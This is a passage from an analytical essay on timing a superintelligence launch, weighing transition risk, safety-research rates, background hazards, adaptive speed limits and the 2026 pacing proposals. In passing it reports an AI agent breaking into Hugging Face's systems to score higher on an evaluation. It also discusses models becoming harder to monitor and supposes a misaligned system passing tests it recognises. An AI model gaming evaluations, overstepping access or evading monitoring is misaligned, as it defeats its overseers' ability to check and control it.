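The rows are not strictly comparable, because people could permanently lose control of their future or a disaster could kill a tenth of them, and either could happen without the other. The summit attendees mostly work on these dangers, so they had probably concluded that the dangers were serious before anyone asked them.

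The format of a question can also change the answers. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and about 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X". Few people can have a settled probability in mind if the format makes that much difference.

Even people who think hard about the subject can disagree widely. In another of the Institute's projects, 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI worked on the question together. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group at 0.12%.

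Forecasters' accuracy in a 2022 tournament gives little reason to prefer either the optimists or the pessimists in such disputes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyzes the tournament, which had 169 participants, at a point when 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

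Both groups of participants clearly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress. It is weaker evidence about transition risk, because someone can be wrong about how soon AI will become powerful but right about how dangerous it will be.

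Some estimates are much higher. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, describes hypothetical outside assessors who judge how dangerous AI companies' plans are. These assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development goes at full speed, and at around 40% under strict regulation that still keeps the United States ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers the numbers "for the sake of example". The 75% is a judgment about one scenario, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at virtually everything in a year and a half. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites lower estimates from surveys of AI researchers, with medians of 5% to 10%, and from Samotsvety, which in 2022 estimated a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before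 2100.

Hardly any of these figures also measure r0, the risk of a launch today. Most respondents allow for the chance that no one builds superintelligence and for safety research done before anyone does, both of which make their answers lower than r0. Suppose a researcher says 5% but thinks there is only a 50% chance that anyone will launch. The researcher's estimate of the risk given a launch is then 10%. If the researcher also expects the launch in ten years, and expects safety research to reduce the risk at a rate of 10% a year until then, a launch today would carry a risk of about 27%. Another researcher who says 5% may have made quite different assumptions, so a planner can't apply the same correction to everyone.

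Agreement among AI systems doesn't resolve this uncertainty, even though Ellsberg counted disagreement as a sign of ambiguity. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The more expensive models gave somewhat higher figures. That spread is much narrower than the researchers', but the models have probably learned from much the same writing, including published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, forecasters or polls. A planner who narrowed the range because the models agree would be counting the same human opinions many times.

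### The risk-reduction rate

The evidence on k is even worse. Measuring k would require knowing the probability of a failed launch at two different dates, and nobody can observe that probability even at one date.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that each month of safety research reduces all later danger by 8.3%. Its author, Li Gan, chose this figure to turn the AI Futures Project's 75% into its 40%, assuming that regulation works like a one-year pause, and did not estimate it from data. The monthly rate amounts to a fall of about 64% a year, compared with the 10% assumed in Binder's example.

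Researchers can measure how often today's models misbehave. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and instead describes tests that count common failures such as deception and flattery. In the underlying study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI systems searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a smaller model. The best methods significantly reduced all ten kinds of failure they targeted. They also worked on a test that the AI researchers had not used, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, did less well.

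This is encouraging because it suggests safety research on known faults could speed up a great deal during a delay, but it doesn't give a value for k. Halving a model's rate of deception on a test wouldn't necessarily halve the chance of a disastrous launch. The faults that already have good tests are probably also the easiest to fix, and a model 4.7 times larger may be very different from a superintelligence. If most of the danger comes from faults that nobody can test for yet, research could improve every score and leave most of the transition risk in place.

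Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also worries that models will become harder to monitor as they do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

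These findings concern particular models and methods, so they don't establish that k is low, but they do show that k depends on what the planner delays. If companies keep building stronger models and postpone only the final launch, the systems that researchers must make safe will keep changing and may become harder to check. k could then be close to zero or even negative. If a pause freezes capabilities, researchers can work on a fixed target, but they can't study the more advanced systems they most need to understand.

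Good behavior by current models also leaves the danger from future ones uncertain. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Both views can be right, since people can't yet test models that don't exist.

k therefore has the least evidence behind it of the three numbers in Binder's model, which makes it harder to claim that waiting is the option with known odds.

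### Whose survival counts

For people now alive, the main danger of waiting is ordinary death, and statisticians measure that very well. Each day 170,000 people die out of a population of roughly 8.3 billion, which is about 0.75% a year.

This is much lower than the 2.5% that Bostrom uses for λ. His rate is constant, but most people die in old age, so fewer people die in the first years of a delay than his model implies. With a k of 10% and 1,400 years of life after a successful launch, the risk worth accepting at launch is about 19% if the death rate is 2.5%, and about 6% if it is 0.75%. The true rate for people now alive would start near 0.75% and rise as they aged. The constant rate is a simplification, not a source of ambiguity, and anyone could replace it with a table of death rates by age.

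Uncertainty about other catastrophes changes λ very little on this view. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone could be either 0.02% or 0.2%. Adding ordinary mortality of 2.5% makes λ about 2.5% or 2.7%. A planner who counts only human extinction leaves out the 2.5%, so the higher value of λ is ten times the lower one.

For people now alive, the serious ambiguity is in r0, k, and the length and quality of life after the launch. Of these, only pessimism about k can favor launching early, so anyone who uses ambiguity aversion to argue for an early launch on behalf of living people must rely mainly on doubts about safety research.

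Waiting and launching both pose ambiguous risks to humanity's survival, but over a short delay the risk from launching is far more ambiguous. If λ is between 0.01% and 0.2% a year, waiting ten years carries an extinction risk of 0.1% to 2%. Estimates of transition risk range from about 2% to 75%, even excluding the most extreme opinions. The range for waiting would have to be much wider than forecasters suggest to come close to that.

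A planner who distrusts the forecasters can widen the range. The nuclear record on its own is consistent with a λ of 2.8%. But a constant hazard that high would leave humanity only about a one-in-eight chance of reaching 2100, which is much more pessimistic than the panels' medians. Without some positive reason to believe it, a λ of 2.8% looks more like a value that hasn't been ruled out than a serious estimate. The same standard should apply to the risk of launching, for which some experts give very high figures and offer reasons.

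The comparison becomes less clear for longer delays. At 0.2% a year, fifty years of waiting carry a risk of almost 10%, and a constant rate is hard to defend over that long because people may invent new weapons. *Dark Speculation* uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of judging future dangers only by past ones. A planner who warns against this habit in estimates of AI risk should also avoid it when estimating the danger of the 2070s.

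A low k also reduces the λ needed to justify an immediate launch. With a launch risk of 20% today and a k of 10%, λ must be at least 2.5%. If k were 1%, a λ of 0.25% would be enough, which is not far above the 0.2% implied by the 2026 survey. So for humanity's survival too, the case for an early launch depends at least as much on doubts about safety research as on fear of other catastrophes.

### Whether the dangers rise together

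A planner who sets each range separately may miss connections between the numbers. The clearest evidence comes from the 2026 panel. In the Forecasting Research Institute's slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one, and the chance by 2100 at 2% and 10%. The median expert also attributes about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one.

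In their explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. This would plausibly raise both λ and r0, since rushing could make it easier to misuse existing systems and harder to check new ones. The survey can't show how much each rises because it counts a pandemic someone designed with AI and a takeover by a superintelligence as the same kind of event, while the timing models treat the first as a danger of waiting and the second as a danger of launching. Some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every kind of catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others thought the dangers that don't involve AI were substantial.

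If λ and r0 rise together, a planner who fears rapid progress has reason both to launch earlier and to launch later. In the worked example, doubling λ and r0 left the launch date almost unchanged. Rapid progress could also raise k, if AI systems do more of the safety research, or lower it, if models become harder to monitor. The planner would need to know which effect is stronger before treating rapid progress as a reason to hurry or to wait.

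The planner also has some control over λ, because the background hazard during a delay depends on what is delayed. A government that slows all AI development faces something closer to the slow scenario, in which the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2%, or about 0.03% a year. A government that postpones only superintelligence, and lets companies deploy everything short of it, faces more of the dangers of the rapid scenario while it waits.

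## Learning during a delay, and rules that need no fixed date

So far the planner has mostly picked a launch date at the start and kept to it. A real planner would watch what happens and could launch sooner after good news or later after bad news.

In the earlier example, the background hazard λ is 0.5%, research cuts the launch risk at a rate k of 10%, and today's launch risk is either 10% or 60%, with equal weight. A neutral planner who has to commit now waits about 20 years and has an 86.2% chance of a good outcome. A planner who could find out the true risk immediately would wait about 7 years if it was 10% and about 25 if it was 60%. Learning the risk would raise the average chance of a good outcome to 87.8% and cut the average delay to about 16 years.

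The prospect of learning can also lengthen a delay. Suppose that λ is 3% and today's risk is either 2% or 38%. The average, 20%, is below the acceptable level of 23%, so a neutral planner with nothing to learn launches today and has an 80% chance of success. If waiting a year would reveal the true risk, the planner should wait. The planner then launches at once if the risk is low and about four years later if it is high, which raises the chance of success to 80.8%. This gain, the option value of waiting, is small here because a year of exposure at a λ of 3% lowers the chance of success by nearly as much as the information raises it.

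Learning adds surprisingly little value under the maxmin rule. In the second example, the worst case is a 38% risk, and the best plan for that case is to launch in five years, whether or not the planner learns after one year which case is true. The maxmin planner's score is therefore 66% with or without the information, although in the good case the information would raise the chance of success from 85% to 95%. The same happens whenever one set of values is the worst at every date, as in most of the worked example. Because the maxmin rule often can't justify waiting in order to learn, a planner who wants to do so needs the smooth ambiguity model or a Bayesian average.

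### Learning by waiting and learning by building

Whether learning favors delay also depends on where the information comes from. In a 2024 model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, society learns about a technology's dangers as time passes, and the best policy is to adopt it gradually. In a 2025 model by Joshua Gans, society learns from adoption itself, which generally favors adopting faster. Gan (2026) draws this contrast in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

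Both kinds of learning occur with AI. Researchers can keep studying existing models during a pause, and some side effects of a technology take years to appear however widely people use it. Other lessons come only from building. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Years of studying weaker models might not have had the same effect.

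If people could learn about superintelligence only by building more capable systems, a planner who stopped all development would face much the same ambiguity in twenty years as today, so waiting to learn more would be self-defeating. But a planner can allow development in steps and learn from each one before allowing the next.

### An adjustable speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning together in *Technology Speed Limits*. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and scaling it further increases the gain or the harm. The firm's payoff is an increasing, convex function of society's payoff, so the firm captures a larger share of the gains than it bears of the harms. The firm may also know more than the regulator about whether the technology is good or bad.

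The regulator works out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. It then caps the firm at that path but lets the firm go slower. The cap moves as the regulator learns, either from the scaling or from the passage of time.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy has a better worst case than the cap. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case the regulator can do no better than its own preferred path, so no policy can guarantee more than that path delivers. The cap guarantees that much. A firm facing it departs from the path only by going slower, and because the firm is more eager than society, anything that persuades it to slow down also justifies slowing down for society.

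A tax does not guarantee this. Suppose, with invented figures, that society would gain 10 from a technology if it is good and lose 20 if it is bad, and that it has a 60% chance of being good. Society's expected loss is 2. A firm that captures all of the gain but bears only a quarter of the harm expects to gain 4, so a tax of 5 stops it. A firm that bears only a tenth of the harm expects to gain 5.2 and goes ahead despite the tax. The cap stops both firms without the regulator needing to know how much of the harm each one bears.

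The cap also solves a problem faced by the maxmin planner, who could make a good plan and later want to abandon it. When the technology has finitely many levels, an adaptive speed limit is, among the policies with the best guarantee, the only one the regulator would always be willing to continue, so it works without a binding promise.

An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), shows what can go wrong without a hard limit. Some harms are rare and extreme, so a firm that has not yet had a disaster grows steadily more confident. It may become just optimistic enough to continue when a regulator with the same belief would stop. Under policies such as a simple tax on research, the resulting losses to society can be unlimited. The students in Tilburg who kept waiting because their project had survived so far may have made a similar mistake, except that their growing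 confidence favored delay.

These results do not show that ambiguity about AI favors caution. The worst case ranges over the firm's information and preferences but not over λ or k, and the regulator has a single probability that the technology is good. A more optimistic regulator would set a faster limit with the same guarantee. The model also has no background hazard, so the only loss from waiting is that benefits arrive later. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to the case where people can use the time to make a bad technology safe, but the rate at which they do so is again known. The theorem is a strong argument for a cap that changes with the evidence, but the speed the cap allows depends on the regulator's beliefs.

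### Build quickly, then pause

A planner can also treat the years before a system exists differently from the years after. Bostrom divides the wait into a first phase, before anyone can deploy superintelligence, and a second, in which the system exists but its developers delay deploying it. In the first phase, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once the second phase starts, they can examine the system itself, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress that soon fades, as in the scenario whose best delay was 1.3 years.

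When the planner can choose only the length of the pause, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. When the planner can also shorten the first phase, Bostrom finds many cases in which the launch should come earlier than it would by default. In some other cases, the planner should still hurry through the first phase and then pause, because a year of safety work achieves more once the system exists.

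Binder's model can show how a pessimist would respond to this. Suppose λ is 0.5%, launching at the earliest possible date carries a 50% risk, and k is 10% before the system exists. Once it exists, k is 100% for two years (the risk falls by 63% a year) and 2% after that. The planner chooses how long to hold back development and how long to pause afterward. Each row of the table changes one assumption.

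| Change | Years of holding back development | Years of pause afterward | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 2 | 4.8% |
| k before the system exists is 5% | none | 2 | 6.8% |
| λ is 1% | none | 2 | 6.8% |
| Risk at the earliest date is 80% | 8.2 | 2 | 4.8% |
| k in the first two years of the pause is 50% | 13.5 | 2 | 4.8% |
| The burst never comes, so k is 2% throughout the pause | 23.5 | none | 4.8% |

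A planner who is pessimistic about λ, or about research on weaker systems, builds as fast as possible and then pauses for the full two years. Ambiguity aversion can thus favor speed in one phase and delay in the next. The planner still takes the full pause because, even at its end, the benefit of another year of such fast progress would far outweigh the added exposure.

The last two rows show the risk in Bostrom's advice to move quickly and pause late, which depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has observed. A pessimist who doubts the burst does the reverse, holding back development for more than twenty years and then launching without a pause. Any maxmin planner who rushes to build because they expect the burst is making an optimistic assumption where it matters most.

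### Testing before the launch

In Bostrom's most elaborate model, the planner learns from tests. When the system first exists, its launch risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The planner then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the seven starting risks, and decides whether to launch or continue the safety work.

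The average risk starts at 50%, and safety work reduces it to 40% by the first test. Passing that test lowers the estimate to about 24%, and failing raises it to about 64%. Bostrom notes that such tests are good at exposing terrible systems but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy usually involves a short delay. Systems launch within a year or two if they keep passing and wait longer if they keep failing. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing sometimes shortens the expected wait and sometimes lowers the risk at launch.

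A strict maxmin planner would keep assuming the worst of the seven values, however many tests the system passed. If each value counts as a separate possible world, a pass does not rule out the worst one, because even a system that started at 99% has a 21% chance of passing the first test. To learn anything, the planner has to drop values that the evidence has made implausible. A system that started at 99% would pass the first five tests only about 1.5% of the time, which seems a fair reason to drop that value. But someone has to decide how small that chance must be to justify that, and the launch date will depend on the answer.

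The model also assumes that AI systems do not game the tests. A misaligned system that recognized a test might pass it at any level of risk, in which case passing would be weak evidence of safety.

If the launch date is flexible, the launch might never happen. Bostrom compares the planner to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. Even without weakness of will, the people in charge might be healthy and middle-aged, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades, and so might their successors. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but considers it a real concern if a single body controls the timing.

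### Fixing the risk or fixing the date

A government could instead commit now to a rule that responds to events. But if nobody knows how well safety research works, the rule cannot fix both the launch risk and the launch date. In Binder's notation, the launch risk is r0 exp(−kT), where T is the launch date and k is the effectiveness of that research. Fixing either the risk or T therefore leaves the other dependent on k.

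Suppose that r0 is 20% and that k could be anything from 5% to 10%. Launching once the risk falls to 4.8% would then mean a delay of between 14 and 29 years, while launching after 14 years would mean a risk of between 4.8% and 9.8%. Ambiguity aversion can favor either rule, depending on λ. If λ is 0.5%, the fixed date has the better worst case, with an 84.0% chance of a good outcome against 82.5% for the fixed risk. If λ is 0.1%, the extra years of delay are much safer, so the fixed risk has the better worst case, with 92.5% against 89.0%.

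Some governments will want to promise limits on both risk and delay. The regulator in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* limits the monthly hazard and caps the delay at a year, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake. The paper's scenario begins once AI fully automates coding, after which development takes 18 months at full speed.

No policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the central estimate. Without any protection, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the limit, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. At the central estimate, each halving takes 2.9 months if a company devotes all its computing power to safety research, so the total is about 17.2 months. The company has 18 months plus the permitted 12, or 30 in all, so it can finish in time only if research is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as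 productive.

That is a lower limit for any policy, because a company that spent all its computing power on safety would never develop anything. Gan's policy of a year of pure safety research followed by normal development comes close to this limit because computing power quadruples during that year. The company can then repeat the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest goes to safety, and customers get nothing until development ends. At 0.69 of the central estimate, the lowest productivity at which this policy keeps both promises, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed benchmark. It is an open question whether any policy works between 0.57 and 0.69.

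The worst case here is taken over a quantity very like k, so the result bears on ambiguity more directly than the speed-limit theorem does. It also shows that a worst-case promise needs evidence, because if productivity could be arbitrarily close to zero, no deadline would be compatible with a strict limit on the final model's hazard.

The scenario limits the hazard to about 5% a month, which would by itself allow a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months. The actual risk under Gan's policy is much lower because the hazard stays far below the limit until near the end.

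Gan places the pause at the start of this period, while Bostrom places it at the end. They differ partly because Gan starts from an already advanced system and partly because they make different assumptions about research. In Gan's scenario, knowledge gained early protects every later model, so a 12-month pause is most valuable at the start, where it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. A later pause becomes clearly better only if stronger models make research much more productive and old knowledge also goes out of date. If productivity triples over the period and half of what researchers learned at the beginning is useless by the end, the best time to pause is just after the ninth month. Even then, the later pause leaves a 27% risk and the early one 30%, so pausing at the wrong time adds far less risk than not pausing.

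Some gains in safety require no delay. Gan also considers a company that takes computing power for safety research from its customers instead of from development, so that every capability arrives on its original date. If customers give up 11.5% of their services over the 18 months, and the company does most of the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Committing to a simple rule before anyone knows how safety research works sacrifices little in this model, unless safety work also speeds up development. This suggests that the planner can sometimes do nearly as well with a fixed rule as with one that depends on later information.

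### The pacing proposals of 2026

The choice between fixing risk and fixing time runs through the proposals that companies and researchers made in 2026. The AI Futures Project offered four options in August. The first three control what companies do with their computing power and models:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%
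- a ban on using a model for AI research until about nine months after its training

They make the schedule fairly predictable but leave the risk uncertain. The fourth is a cap on the existential risk each company creates, for example 1% a month, as estimated by independent assessors. The group considers the cap ideal but hard to implement well. It prefers a cap to fixed shares of computing power partly because fixed shares add most of the extra time early, when the group thinks time is worth less. It would tighten the cap if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China accelerated.

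Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower development in a September essay and gave details in a second one on November 30. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles Amodei wants in legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successors. This waiting period is fixed, unlike Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap, which changes with the evidence.

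Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait for each AI model would postpone superintelligence by about four months. Anthropic's voluntary version, a 14-day wait, would postpone it by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

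The value of a four-month delay depends on k, the rate at which safety research reduces the launch risk. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, 126 days would reduce a 20% risk to about 19.3%. At the rate in Gan's scenario, 8.3% a month, the same delay would reduce it to 14%. Amodei argued in his first essay that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. Two years would reduce a 20% risk to 16.4% at the slower rate and 2.5% at the faster one. People who agree about the danger may therefore disagree about whether such a delay is worthwhile only because they expect safety research to reduce the risk at different rates.

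Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says Amodei's second essay is a step in the right direction but does not go far enough. Even if the launch slipped by the full six weeks, a 20% risk would fall only to about 19.8% at the slower rate of progress and 17.8% at the faster one.

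Counting days may undervalue the decision, though. Amodei's stated purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. Six weeks of that work could matter more than six weeks of general research. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related point to Fortune (2026) about earlier slowdowns. He wanted pacing that is predictable and verifiable across all the leading companies, and thought the companies were still not using the time to put serious preventive controls in place.

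Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He argues that slowing to 50 is not enough and the driver has to stop. This argument from ambiguity is a good one if the fog will lift on its own. If the driver can see more only by moving, it is better to creep forward and stop whenever the ground looks doubtful. Häggström now likens Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 to 85, which would be too little in either case.

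### If rivals use the delay

The usual objection to slowing down is that someone else will carry on. The timing model can include a rival by adding one term. Let μ be the yearly chance that a rival launches first and rb the risk of the rival's launch. If a rival's success is as good for the world as the planner's own, waiting pays as long as

k r > λ(1 − r) + μ(rb − r).

Suppose the planner's risk r is 20%, k is 10% and λ is 0.5%. Waiting another year then makes the launch about 2 percentage points safer but adds about 0.4 points of risk from background hazards. If a rival has a yearly chance μ of 10% of launching first, with a 50% risk, waiting adds another 3 points of risk, and the planner should launch now. Launching now becomes the better choice once μ exceeds about 5%.

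The extra loss depends on the difference between the two risks, so a rival who is just as careful gives the planner no reason to hurry, at least when the goal is the best outcome for the world. The planner therefore has to be equally pessimistic about both risks. A company will rush if it fears that a rival's launch might carry a 50% risk but trusts its own estimate of 20% for itself. If it admits that its own risk could also be 50%, the last term disappears and it should wait. When every company assumes the worst only about its rivals, they all rush, and each can defend doing so as prudent.

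Companies also have private reasons to race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the eventual launch is more dangerous. If the market is large enough, firms race even though each expects to be worse off for reaching AGI. A planner for the whole world would not choose that outcome under any attitude to ambiguity, so preventing it requires changing the firms' incentives.

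A company that is ahead can still use its lead to pause and work on safety. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. However, the leads are short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

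Slowing down might also slow the rivals. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal the models or the methods behind them, so weaker American systems would leave them less to copy. If so, μ falls when the leader slows down, which partly weakens the objection. The size of this effect is unclear, because a rival that depends less on copying would hardly be affected.

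Lifland argues that making the danger very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. The group's preferred plan has no fixed date. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. American companies would resume only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would therefore also be a way to learn about μ, which no amount of safety research can reveal.
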